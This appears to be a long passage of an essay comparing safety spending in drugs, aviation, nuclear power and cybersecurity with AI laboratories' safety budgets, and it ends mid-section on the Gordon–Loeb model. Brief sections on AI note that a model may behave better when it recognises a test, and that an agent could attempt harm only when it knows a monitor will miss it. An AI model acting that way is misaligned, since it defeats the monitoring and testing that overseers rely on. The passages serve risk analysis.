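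Efficacy research arguably counts as safety work too. Regulators can't decide whether a drug's risks are acceptable without knowing its benefits, and an ineffective drug can be dangerous if patients take it instead of one that works. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, the US Congress required companies to prove their drugs effective as well as safe. Still, the broad share is a generous measure of safety spending, because a trial can be very expensive when the drug's benefit is modest, even if its risks are low, as the calculation for the two Phase III trials shows.

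### The price of waiting

People often quote the cost of a new drug, which can run to billions of dollars, to show how much drug companies spend on testing. These figures can't be compared directly with a budget because they usually add the cost of capital to the money actually spent, including money spent on other drugs that failed. The cost of capital is the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited for the drug to reach the market. Economists call the total the capitalised cost.

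*Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs*, which examined 63 drugs, used a cost of capital of 10.5% a year. At that rate, $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as $271 million, and $100 million spent five years before approval counts as $165 million. If a company spent the first sum on laboratory work and the second on trials, its cash cost would be $200 million and its capitalised cost would be $436 million. Laboratory work would make up 50% of the cash cost but 62% of the capitalised cost, because that money was spent earlier.

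If the regulator asked for another year of follow-up before approval, and the extra work cost almost nothing, the capitalised cost would rise by about $46 million. The company's spending on testing, and testing's share of R&D spending, would not change.

The same effect appears in the best-known estimate, which Joseph DiMasi and colleagues published in 2016 using confidential data on 106 drugs from 10 large companies. According to the Congressional Budget Office, preclinical work took 31% of these companies' R&D spending and trials took 69%. Including capital costs changes the shares to 43% and 57%.

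The companies spent about $1.5 billion for each approved drug, including spending on drugs that failed. The Congressional Budget Office puts the capitalised total at $2.3 billion in 2019 dollars, while *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* puts it at around $2.8 billion.

A more recent estimate is far lower. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, put the average cost of developing a drug at $173 million in 2018 dollars. Including failures raises the average to $516 million, and adding capital costs raises it to $879 million.

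| What the cost includes | DiMasi and colleagues, from later accounts | Sertkaya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the drug, without failures | $375 million for trials alone | $173 million, including $117 million for trials |
| Spending with failures | $1.5 billion | $516 million |
| Spending with failures and capital costs | $2.3 billion to $2.8 billion | $879 million |

On each line, the earlier estimate is about three times the later one. Comparing $2.8 billion with $173 million, which come from different lines, would make the estimates seem to differ by a factor of 16.

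The remaining difference is large. DiMasi's sample came from large companies, which may run more expensive trials. A few extremely expensive drugs can also pull up an average, as James (2025) reported of a study by the research institute RAND. In *R&D Costs of New Medicines*, Simoens and Huys (2021) found that published estimates ranged from $944 million to $2,826 million in 2019 prices.

The estimates agree much more closely on the share that goes to trials. It was 69% in DiMasi's study and 68% in Sertkaya and Berger's report, which uses the same cost model as the 2024 paper. Simoens and Huys found that trials made up 50% to 58% of the full cost per medicine, in line with the 57% in DiMasi's study after capitalisation. The agreement may partly come from shared methods, since Sertkaya and Berger followed DiMasi's approach. Still, the share looks like a more dependable benchmark than the dollar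 cost, as long as it is clear whether the cost of capital is included.

Long development times harm patients as well as investors. EFPIA gives an average of 12 to 13 years between a drug's first synthesis and its arrival on the market, and some patients die in that time whom the drug would have saved. If a new drug would save 2,000 lives a year, delaying it for another year of trials would lose about 2,000 lives. If those trials had a 3% chance of revealing a hidden danger that would otherwise kill 40,000 people before anyone noticed, they would save about 1,200 lives on average, so the delay wouldn't be worth it. If the chance were 10%, they would save about 4,000 lives on average, and the regulator should insist on them.

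Regulators may not weigh deaths from bad drugs and deaths from delayed approvals equally. Doctors can often identify the patients a bad drug killed, and newspapers can interview their families, but nobody knows which patients an earlier approval would have saved. A regulator who fears blame will therefore tend to ask for too much testing, but companies gain from selling early and have a reason to want too little. We can't assume that the industry's current spending on trials is the right amount.

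More money can also speed up drug development. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government gave seven manufacturers more than $19 billion to develop and produce vaccines or treatments. The Congressional Budget Office reports that companies combined early trial phases and built factories while trials were still running, risking wasted money if the vaccines failed. Three of the vaccines had emergency authorisation about a year after the first US diagnosis. Most drug development is much slower, and IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) found that trials took longer in 2024 than in 2023.

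Sertkaya and Berger estimated what ten possible reforms would save. The largest saving, 27% of expected development costs, came from a more efficient FDA review and better contact between the agency and companies. The approval stage takes only 2.7% of R&D spending in the latest survey, so most of the saving must come from outside that stage. Their model also accounts for shorter development times and better chances of success, but not for the reform's cost to the FDA. Similarly, if an AI laboratory holds back a finished model for more tests, its safety share will include the cost of the tests but not the income it loses by waiting.

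### What the drug benchmark can say about AI

Regulators require drug companies to produce evidence before they sell a drug, but don't set the share of R&D that companies must spend on it. That share depends on what the evidence costs, which can change while the standard of safety stays the same. Suppose a company spends $100 million on laboratory work and $100 million on trials, then finds a trial design that gives equally good evidence for $75 million. Its testing share falls from 50% to 43%, although its patients are just as safe. AI developers can run many tests on computers in hours or days, without clinics or years of follow-up, so a developer that spends a much smaller share on testing than a drug company isn't necessarily less careful.

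However, the drug industry's share is probably too low a standard for AI when we consider who bears the harm. A drug mostly harms the people who take it. They can weigh the risk with a doctor, trials increase the number of people exposed phase by phase, and a regulator can take the drug off the market. AI failures could harm people who never used the system, and the most serious failures that experts worry about might be irreversible.

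Drug companies also have mature methods to spend their money on. When a trial leaves too much uncertainty, they can enrol more patients, and a statistician can calculate in advance roughly how much that will help. AI developers have no comparable method for the most serious risks. Unlike a drug, a capable AI model may recognise a test and behave better during it. If so, repeating the test ten thousand times would add little, and the money might be better spent on inventing a better test. A field with poor methods should probably spend more of its safety budget on research than the drug industry does.

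Clinical trials correspond to the evaluation of finished models before release, and monitoring a model in use resembles Phase IV. A fair comparison with the broad share would count all of a laboratory's evaluation and monitoring, including tests of usefulness such as whether a model writes good code, because drug trials measure usefulness too. Setting Anthropic's 6% against the drug industry's 52% would compare research, measured in compute, with testing, measured in money.

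Alignment research, which studies how to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend, has no close counterpart in the survey. The nearest is toxicology, which mostly applies established tests to a particular compound. Broader research on how diseases work and how drugs affect the body is a better match, but governments pay for much of it. The OECD reported that governments in 35 countries budgeted $73 billion for health research in 2022, when the pharmaceutical industry spent $129 billion on R&D. According to the Congressional Budget Office, every drug that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2016 drew in some way on research funded by the National Institutes of Health, the main US agency for medical research.

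The office also gives an economic reason for this division. A company that discovers a new drug target can't easily keep the knowledge to itself, so competitors share the benefit and private companies do less basic research than would be best for society. The same reasoning applies to an alignment method that any laboratory could copy once it was published. But public funding for AI safety research is tiny compared with public funding for medicine. Unless that changes, AI laboratories would have to pay for the kind of research that drug companies get largely from the state, so a share based on drug companies' own R&D would be too low for them.

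Drug companies can also rely on testing because they can discard drugs that fail. About 88 of every 100 drugs that enter trials never reach the market, and the company never has to find out how to make most of those safe. A frontier laboratory develops only a few models at a time, at enormous cost, so when a test reveals a dangerous fault, the laboratory will usually want to repair the model and release it. That requires research on how to repair such faults, in addition to the testing that finds them.

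## Aircraft certification and nuclear licensing: the cost of preventing rare disasters

A drug trial with 3,000 patients will almost certainly include cases of a side effect that harms one patient in a hundred, but no programme of test flights is long enough to reveal a fault that would bring down one flight in ten million. Aircraft makers and nuclear power companies have to prevent disasters that they can't expect to see in testing. To people who worry mainly about a rare catastrophe, these industries therefore seem more comparable to AI than drug companies do. Both industries have elaborate methods for preventing such disasters, but it is hard to establish how much they spend on prevention.

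### One in a billion

Before an airliner can carry passengers in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify its design. One of the certification rules, 25.1309, covers systems such as flight controls, electrical power and instruments. The manufacturer must work out how each system might fail and how much harm would follow. The worse the harm, the rarer the failure has to be, on a scale given in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

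| Severity of failure | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

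The FAA accepts ordinary industry practice for minor failures, so the manufacturer doesn't have to calculate anything. For catastrophic failures, the manufacturer must meet the probability limit and also show that no single failure could cause the catastrophe. A part whose loss would bring down the aircraft therefore needs a backup, however reliable the part is.

The figure of one in a billion dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were preparing to certify Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The FAA describes their reasoning as follows.

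1. Severe accidents of all kinds happened about once in every million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, so accidents of that kind should happen less than once in 10 million hours.
3. An aircraft has at most 100 different system failures that could be catastrophic. Sharing one in 10 million equally among 100 failures gives one in a billion for each.

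The regulators took the last step because adding up the probabilities of every hazard on the aircraft had proved impractical. Vertical, an aviation magazine, starts instead from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. Ten percent of that is four per 10 million hours, so on this account the target of one per 10 million was meant as an improvement. The target therefore either kept system safety roughly where it was or required a fourfold improvement, depending on which account is right.

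The count of 100 potentially catastrophic failures was also an assumption. If an aircraft had 300, each exactly at its limit, their combined probability would be three times the target. The FAA keeps the limit because aircraft designed with its help have proved acceptably safe in service. It also warns that meeting the limit doesn't by itself prove compliance if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and that the limit is not a goal for the accident rate.

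If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. A failure at the limit of one in a billion per hour would have about a 9% chance of happening at least once in that time. To demonstrate such a rate by flying, with 95% confidence, the manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without the failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night about 340 years.

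Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the parts. Suppose an aircraft needs at least one of two identical control channels, and each channel fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent and the crew checks both channels before a one-hour flight, the chance of losing both is one in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. But suppose one failure in every thousand has a cause that also disables the other channel, such as a leak that soaks both. The chance of losing both then rises to about one in 100 million, ten times the limit. Much certification work goes into looking for such shared causes.

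### Software has no failure rate

Hydraulic pumps wear out, and engineers can count how often similar pumps have failed, but software fails because someone made a mistake in specifying or writing it. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it relies on "development assurance", a disciplined process for finding mistakes. The process becomes stricter as the possible harm grows.

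For software, manufacturers normally follow DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011. It assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst failure it could cause. Each level has a list of objectives, and someone other than the developer has to check some of them.

| Level | Worst failure the software could cause | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
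|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The number of objectives is a poor guide to cost. Level A has only two more than Level B, but it requires far more independent checking and more thorough tests. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a program might let the brakes engage if the aircraft is on the ground and either the wheels are spinning or the pilot has pressed a switch. Two tests could make that decision come out both true and false, but Level A requires at least four. A decision with ten conditions requires at least eleven.

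A manufacturer that meets all 71 objectives has shown that it built the software carefully, but none of the objectives sets a limit on the probability of failure. Regulators accept evidence of careful development in place of evidence that the software will fail less than once in a billion hours.

### What certification costs

No reliable industry-wide figure exists for how much of the cost of developing an aircraft goes to certification. Manufacturers publish their total R&D spending but don't list certification separately, and they would have trouble doing so because the same test flight can measure both safety and fuel consumption.

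Aircraft electronics consultants have estimated that following DO-178C, or its predecessor, adds from about 25% to well over 100% to the cost of developing software. Compliance would then make up between about 20% and more than half of the total cost. These estimates are weak because the consultants sell help with certification and rarely publish the project accounts behind their figures.

Even a reliable share of that size might be weak evidence of how much safety costs. Brent Hailpern and Padmanabhan Santhanam of IBM wrote in 2002 that debugging, testing and verification could easily take 50% to 75% of the cost of developing ordinary commercial software. Companies check that software because customers won't pay for programs that don't work. A manufacturer that spends half its software budget on verification may be spending much of that half for the same reason.

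Software is also only part of an aircraft's cost. If a programme costs $10 billion, including $1 billion for software, and half of the software money goes to verification, software verification is 5% of the programme's cost. Comparing safety's share of an AI laboratory's total budget with "aviation's 50%" would therefore be misleading, because the 50% is a share of software spending alone.

### The 737 MAX

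The FAA spent five years certifying Boeing's 737 MAX and approved it in March 2017. Two of the aircraft later crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. After the crashes, the FAA said its staff had put about 110,000 hours into the certification and had flown or supported 297 test flights.

In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a system called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing it down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A single sensor failure could therefore lead to a crash, which rule 25.1309 was supposed to prevent.

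Boeing's analysis allowed this design because it classed a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure, not a catastrophic one. A major failure may have a single cause and may happen as often as once in 100,000 flight hours. The classification depended on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had found the result catastrophic.

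The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. Under its current guidance, a manufacturer may assume the crew will respond correctly to a failure if they can recognise it and the response doesn't overload them. This assumption can greatly lower the calculated risk. Suppose a system falsely activates once in a million flight hours, and one crew in ten fails to recover. There will be one crash in 10 million hours, a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure. If the analysis assumes that every crew recovers, the calculated crash rate is zero.

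More software verification would probably not have helped, because verification under DO-178C mainly checks whether software meets its requirements. The MCAS software did what Boeing's requirements specified, but those requirements were dangerous.

The FAA also left much of the work to Boeing. US law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The US transport department's inspector general later found that the FAA at first kept most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX under its own control, but had delegated 79 of 91 to Boeing by November 2016. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to assess it independently. Delegation has advantages, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the agency. But they worked for a company that wanted airlines to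 be able to switch pilots to the new model without simulator training. Boeing had promised one customer, Southwest Airlines, $1 million off the price of each aircraft if such training proved necessary.

At $150 an hour, the FAA's 110,000 hours would have cost $16.5 million. Boeing must have spent much more on certification, but there is no public total. In January 2020 the company put its losses from the crashes and the grounding of the fleet at more than $18 billion, and the final figure was higher. US transport officials valued preventing a death at roughly $11 million at the time, so preventing the 346 deaths would have been worth about $3.8 billion. Boeing's own loss was several times that. The company therefore had ample financial reason to find the fault, unlike the chemical firm whose neighbours bear most of the damage, but it still misjudged the danger.

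Regulators misjudged again between the two crashes. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

Congress responded to the crashes with a certification law in 2020. On its instruction, the FAA's guidance now puts more emphasis on clearly documenting how systems can fail and how quickly pilots respond. The agency also revised rule 25.1309. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the revision is meant to reduce the risk of accidents like those that had happened in service and the risk from new technology. Judging the original certification by its budget would have given no reason to change the guidance or the rule.

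### Does a quarter of a nuclear plant's cost go to safety?

Unlike aviation, nuclear power seems to have a figure for the share of cost spent on safety. ptd (2026) states in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* that nuclear plants often spend 20% to 30% of their capital cost, the cost of building the plant, on "safety protocols and procedures". The midpoint of that range is one basis for the post's proposal that AI companies devote 25% of their compute to safety.

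The 20% to 30% range should count as unconfirmed because it rests on two engineering sources. One is a document in the US Energy Department's technical archive. The other summarises what reactor vendors told a European group about small modular reactors, which are meant to be cheaper because factories can build much of them. The relevant answer appears to concern Hitachi's design, and a vendor's answer about one small reactor can't show what large plants often spend. Two documents are also weak support for a claim about the whole industry, unless one of them surveys the accounts of many finished plants.

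ptd describes the range as a lower bound. If it is, its midpoint is too low to be a typical value, and a typical plant would spend more than 25%. The range is also a share of capital cost, so it leaves out most of the cost of following procedures, which is an operating cost.

The usual accounts for a nuclear plant list costs such as buildings, reactor equipment, turbines and engineering, with no separate line for safety. Anyone estimating safety spending has to decide how much of each cost to include. Here is how that estimate might look for a hypothetical plant that cost $6 billion to build.

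| What counts as safety spending | Amount | Share of capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling, emergency shutdown and backup power | $0.6 billion | 10% |
| The same, plus the containment building | $1.2 billion | 20% |
| The same, plus the extra cost of nuclear-grade parts, inspections and records | $2.1 billion | 35% |
| The same, plus the reactor vessel and main cooling pipes | $2.7 billion | 45% |

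The reactor vessel is the hardest item to classify because the plant needs it both to make electricity and to keep radioactive material away from the public. Depending on how such items are classified, 20% to 30% is a plausible estimate of safety's share of the cost, but so are figures well outside that range.

Running costs give a much smaller figure. The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of regulation, estimated in *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* (2017) that each plant spent $7.4 million to $15.5 million a year on regulatory costs, mostly paperwork. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 92% of the time and sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $320 million a year, so these costs are about 2% to 5% of revenue. The think tank also counted $219 million of regulatory liabilities per plant, largely for long-term waste disposal. Someone who wanted a low nuclear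 benchmark for AI could cite the 2%, which has a better source than the 25%.

### What the safety rules added

Much more research has gone into why US nuclear plants became so expensive. The economist Charles Komanoff found in 1981 that their cost per kilowatt, after inflation, had more than doubled between 1971 and 1978, and attributed most of the increase to safety requirements. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that ever-stricter regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant. By Cohen's figures, the steel needed for a plant of a given output rose by 41% during the 1970s, and the concrete by 27%.

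Increases of that size in materials can't quadruple a plant's cost on their own, so labour, engineering and delay must have contributed far more. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traced 72% of the rise in US construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as off-site engineering and the supervision of workers. It also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety regulation explained only part of this increase, because workers had also become much less productive.

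Safety rules may account for some of the 72%. A new rule can require engineers to redo their calculations and supervisors to witness more inspections, and both would count as indirect costs. But poor management would also raise indirect costs. What is Nuclear's *Economics of nuclear power* names another cause, cost-plus contracts, which repay builders whatever they spend and add a profit. A builder with such a contract has little reason to resist expensive changes, whether they come from the regulator or from its own mistakes.

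These studies concern the increase in cost, not safety's share of the total. Suppose a plant's cost rises from $2 billion to $6 billion after adjusting for inflation, and safety rules cause a third of the rise. The rules have added about $1.3 billion, or 22% of the final cost. If the original plant already included $400 million of safety equipment, and the cost of that equipment didn't change, safety's share of the total is 29%. Someone arguing about AI could cite either percentage.

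Some of the money bought very little safety. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how rules changed while nuclear plants were under construction, so that in the worst cases builders had to redo extensive work. If a builder installed pipe supports for $40 million, then had to tear them out and install stronger ones for $60 million, the accounts would show $100 million for supports, although the stronger ones might have cost $50 million at the start. An AI laboratory that did its safety work twice would score better on a benchmark based on such accounts.

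Other rules followed real accidents. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the sealing foam. The fire burned cables for several safety systems, including systems meant to back each other up. This was the kind of shared cause of failure that aircraft engineers look for, and new fire protection standards followed. The Cato Institute accepts that experience at least partly justifies such rules, but says nobody knows whether the growth in regulation as a whole was cost-effective.

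Excessive spending on nuclear safety can also cause deaths elsewhere. Worldwide, coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mainly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes a small fraction of one. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If the cost of safety rules leads a utility to generate that electricity from average coal plants instead, about 200 more people will die each year. The number would be lower for modern coal plants with good filters, and today the alternative may be gas or solar power. Judged on deaths alone, the extra safety spending is justified only if it prevents more deaths than the switch causes.

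Engineers can assess the marginal return on a single safety measure without knowing the average share of spending that the industry devotes to safety. The UK government's *TEA Project 4 Vol 1 Assessment of UK Regulatory Regime for SMRs* found that British requirements for protection systems might force significant changes to small reactor designs, with a potentially large effect on the cost per megawatt. It recommended that vendors facing such a change calculate whether the reduction in risk would justify the cost.

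### Do the comparisons hold for AI?

Engineers in both industries can estimate how often components fail. A nuclear engineer can count failures among thousands of valves, combine the failure rates of different components, and compare designs, even if the final number is rough. There is no accepted method for making such an estimate for an AI system's behaviour. A laboratory can measure how often a model misbehaves in a set of tests, but the result applies only to situations like those tested, and nobody knows how to list all the others. This also makes it harder to set risk thresholds for AI.

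Backups are also harder to build for AI. Two copies of the same model have the same flaws, so using one to check the other is like fitting two sensors that ice up in the same cloud. A different monitor helps more, but engineers would still need to know whether the failures are independent. Suppose an AI agent attempts something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, and a monitor misses one harmful action in 100. If the failures are independent, harm gets through once in a million tasks. But an agent, unlike a valve, could choose when to fail. If it attempts harm only when it can tell that the monitor will miss it, harm gets through once in 10,000 tasks, as often as it would with no monitor.

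DO-178C would be hard to apply to a language model, even though it doesn't require a failure rate. It requires developers to write down what the software should do and to trace each part of the program back to a requirement. Developers train a language model on enormous amounts of data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can point to the numbers inside the model that carry out a given requirement and show that they do nothing else. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, are trying to make that sort of inspection possible.

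Like drug trials, certification mostly applies known methods. The aviation and nuclear industries once had to develop those methods, as AI safety researchers do now. In 1954, after two Comet airliners had broken up in flight, British government researchers put a complete Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked. They found that repeated pressurisation could cause fatal cracks much sooner than the designers had expected. The US government later ran an experimental reactor in Idaho to learn what happens when a reactor loses its coolant. Manufacturers still use knowledge from work like this, mostly without paying for it, so their budgets don't include what it cost to develop the methods they now apply.

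The harms also differ in size and in who bears them. An air crash mostly kills people on board, and the aircraft's maker can lose billions. A nuclear accident can do far more damage than the plant's owner can pay for. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at ¥21.5 trillion, about $190 billion, and by then the state had taken control of the plant's operator. US law limits the nuclear industry's liability for an accident to roughly $16 billion. An AI laboratory that could cause a catastrophe is more like a reactor owner than an aircraft maker in this respect.

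Aviation has a stronger case than nuclear power for having spent enough on safety. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one passenger. Certification explains only part of this record, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also became safer, and their separate budgets would not count toward the manufacturer's safety share. Nuclear power's record could support a claim of too much spending or too little, depending on how one weighs the reactors that were never built against the Fukushima accident.

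Aircraft certification therefore provides no percentage to apply to AI, and the nuclear percentage is unconfirmed. Even if 25% were right, it would be a share of the cost of building one plant, including the protective equipment inside it. A laboratory that spent $1 billion developing a model could match that share by spending $250 million of it on tests, misuse filters and monitoring for that model. The $250 million would not include research equivalent to the Comet tank and the Idaho reactor.

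## Cybersecurity: security as a share of IT budgets

Many companies keep a separate budget for cybersecurity, and several organisations survey those budgets every year, whereas aircraft makers don't publish what they spend on certification. In one respect, cybersecurity also resembles AI safety more closely than aviation does, because hackers look for gaps in a defence, as an AI agent with harmful aims might.

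Recent surveys put security spending at roughly 6% to 11% of the IT budget. Anthropic's 6% for safety research is at the bottom of that range, but there are good reasons to doubt that companies spend the right amount on security.

### What the surveys found

The best European figures come from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Its latest report, *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), uses data from 1,080 professionals at organisations in sectors that EU law treats as highly critical, such as energy, transport and health. Large enterprises made up 83% of the sample. Security accounted for 9% of IT budgets in 2024.

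IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) gives a higher figure for the United States, 10.9% of IT budgets. IANS, a research and advisory firm, and the recruitment firm Artico Search surveyed 587 security chiefs. The share rose or held steady each year from 8.6% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2024, then fell.

Two other surveys found lower shares. Avasant's *IT Security Making Up More of the IT Budget* (2025) puts security at around 7% of IT spending, up from about 2% a decade earlier. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports 5.8% for retail and hospitality companies. That figure comes from a survey of more than 200 security chiefs, according to *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* by RH-ISAC, the two industries' group for sharing information about threats.

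| Source | Who answered | Year of spending | Security's share of IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippou and colleagues | 1,080 professionals in critical sectors across the EU | 2024 | 9% |
| IANS | 587 security chiefs, 88% of them in the US | 2025 | 10.9% |
| Avasant | Organisations of all sizes | 2025 | About 7% of operating spending |
| Help Net Security | More than 200 retail and hospitality security chiefs | 2025 | 5.8% |

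A company's sector seems to matter more than its size. Avasant found that small organisations spent 6.3% of their IT budgets on security and larger ones about 7%. Financial companies spent 10.9% in 2020, according to a survey by Deloitte and the financial industry's threat-sharing body, almost twice the share that retail and hospitality companies reported five years later. The gap may be growing, because IANS found that security budgets grew by more than 5% in finance, insurance and technology in 2025, while those in retail and healthcare were among the slowest to grow.

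### Why the surveys disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from accounting. Avasant counts depreciation on security equipment bought in earlier years but leaves out new capital spending, whereas ENISA asks for capital and operating spending together. Suppose a company spends $6 million on security staff and services and buys $3 million of equipment, which it writes off equally over three years. Its first-year security spending would be $7 million by Avasant's method and $9 million by ENISA's.

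The share also depends on the method of averaging. The organisations in ENISA's survey spent an average of €6.9 million on security and €94.6 million on IT, which would make security's share 7%, not 9%. Both figures can be correct, because averaging the shares counts every company equally, while dividing total security spending by total IT spending gives more weight to companies with large IT budgets. For example, if one company spends €1 million of a €10 million IT budget on security and another spends €4 million of €100 million, their shares average 7%, but security takes only 4.5% of their combined budgets.

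The retail figures are harder to reconcile. Help Net Security reports that retailers spent 0.75% of revenue on security and 3.9% on IT, which would make security 19% of IT spending instead of 5.8%. Perhaps different companies answered different questions, or a few heavy spenders raised one of the averages.

Even in a consistent survey, security's share of the IT budget can be misleading when the total budget changes. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) covers 355 companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Their security budgets grew by 5% on average in 2025, but security's share of IT fell because a disproportionate part of the new money went to AI and other infrastructure. If a company with $10 million for security in a $100 million IT budget added $25 million for AI computing, security's share would drop from 10% to 8% without any cut in protection.

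Some security spending never appears in the security budget. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* that 38% of organisations in IANS's September 2026 survey paid for AI in security through their IT, data or innovation budgets. Philippou and colleagues warn in the companion to ENISA's report that a change in survey results from one year to the next may also come from a change in who answered.

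For an AI laboratory, the choice of denominator matters far more than the differences between surveys. IANS puts security spending at 0.69% of revenue and 10.9% of IT budgets, which implies that a typical company spends about 6% of its revenue on IT. A laboratory with $10 billion in revenue and $6 billion in compute spending would spend $69 million on security if it matched the revenue share, but $654 million if it matched the IT share and counted compute as IT.

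### Protection instead of research

Almost all security spending goes on running defences. In IANS's 2025 survey, staff accounted for 39% of the security budget, software 29% and outsourcing 12%. The rest went to projects, hardware, training and discretionary spending, and none of the survey's eight categories was research. By 2026, software had risen to 35% and staff had fallen to 37%.

Companies pay for some research indirectly, because the price of security software includes the vendor's development costs. If vendors spend a fifth of their software revenue on R&D, and software is 35% of the security budget, then 7% of security spending goes to R&D. For a company that devotes 9% of its IT budget to security, that is about 0.6% of the IT budget, and most of it would fund product development rather than new knowledge about security.

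At an AI laboratory, the closest counterpart to cybersecurity spending is spending on safeguards and on protecting models from theft. Anthropic's 6% counts research, so it measures the search for new methods, while the surveyed 9% measures the cost of running existing ones. A retailer can spend nothing on research because it can buy what vendors have already invented. No vendor sells a finished method for making a highly capable model safe, so a laboratory that copied the retailer's budget would have little to buy.

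### Does the average company spend enough?

Surveys suggest that factors other than risk often matter more when companies set their security budgets, so the average may not be a reasonable guide to adequate spending. In ENISA's survey, 70% of organisations named compliance with regulation as a main driver of their investment, while 29% or fewer named each of geopolitical threats, past incidents and insurers' requirements. Hinton reports that 78% of US security chiefs with shrinking budgets blamed companywide cost-cutting, while 48% of those with growing budgets cited higher risk. Muncaster (2026), in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*, reports that IANS concluded the two factors that mattered most for budget growth were who owns the company and how well it is doing financially.

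There are also signs of weak protection. Philippou and colleagues found that 28% of organisations took more than three months to fix critical vulnerabilities, and 30% had not tested or assessed their security in the past year. In IANS's 2025 survey, only 11% of security chiefs thought they had adequate staff. The staffing figure deserves some scepticism, since few managers say they have enough people when asked about budgets. The slow fixes are stronger evidence, though money may not be the only problem, because updating a hospital's critical systems can mean taking them out of service.

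Comparing companies that spend more on security with companies that spend less doesn't show whether the spending prevents breaches. A bank that spends 12% of its IT budget on security may suffer more breaches than a bakery that spends 4%, because banks are more attractive targets. Companies also tend to raise their security budgets after a breach, so high spending can be a result of losses. Ravi Sen and Sharad Borle found in 2015 that higher spending on IT security went with a higher risk of data breaches across US states and industries, but this correlation doesn't show that security spending causes breaches.

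In a 2014 study of US healthcare organisations, Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson found that those which invested in security before an incident had fewer later failures than those which invested in response to one. Voluntary investment also worked better than investment made under outside pressure. Corey Angst and colleagues found in 2017 that using more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches at US hospitals, but that it helped more where hospitals had built security into their work instead of adopting it for show. Because so much security spending is for compliance, these findings weaken the case for treating the average as adequate. They do not show how much more, if anything, a typical company should spend.

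The spread of AI-assisted hacking in 2026 is another reason for doubt. The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* reported in September that the threat was pushing companies to raise their security budgets, and that big buyers planned to spend much more on AI models that detect vulnerabilities. The consultancy BCG surveyed about 300 security leaders and found that over 80% were continuing to increase budgets into 2027. However, planned increases do not always happen. In IANS's 2026 survey, 64% expected an increase the following year, but only 45% had received one in 2026, and median growth was zero.

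The surveyed shares mostly describe spending in 2024 and 2025. If attackers can now find and exploit flaws faster, a company that takes three months to fix them is in more danger than it was then, even if its security share hasn't changed. But a rise in attacks doesn't prove that companies should have spent more. Even a company that spends the right amount will suffer some breaches, so working out that amount requires a model.

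### The Gordon–Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published the best-known model of security spending in 2002. In their model, a company has information that attackers will breach with probability v if it spends nothing more on protection. A breach would cost the company L. If the company spends an additional z on protection, the probability falls to S(z, v). Gordon and Loeb assumed diminishing returns, so each extra dollar lowers the probability by less than the one before.

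The spending reduces the expected loss by [v − S(z, v)]L. The company therefore chooses z to maximise

[v − S(z, v)]L − z.

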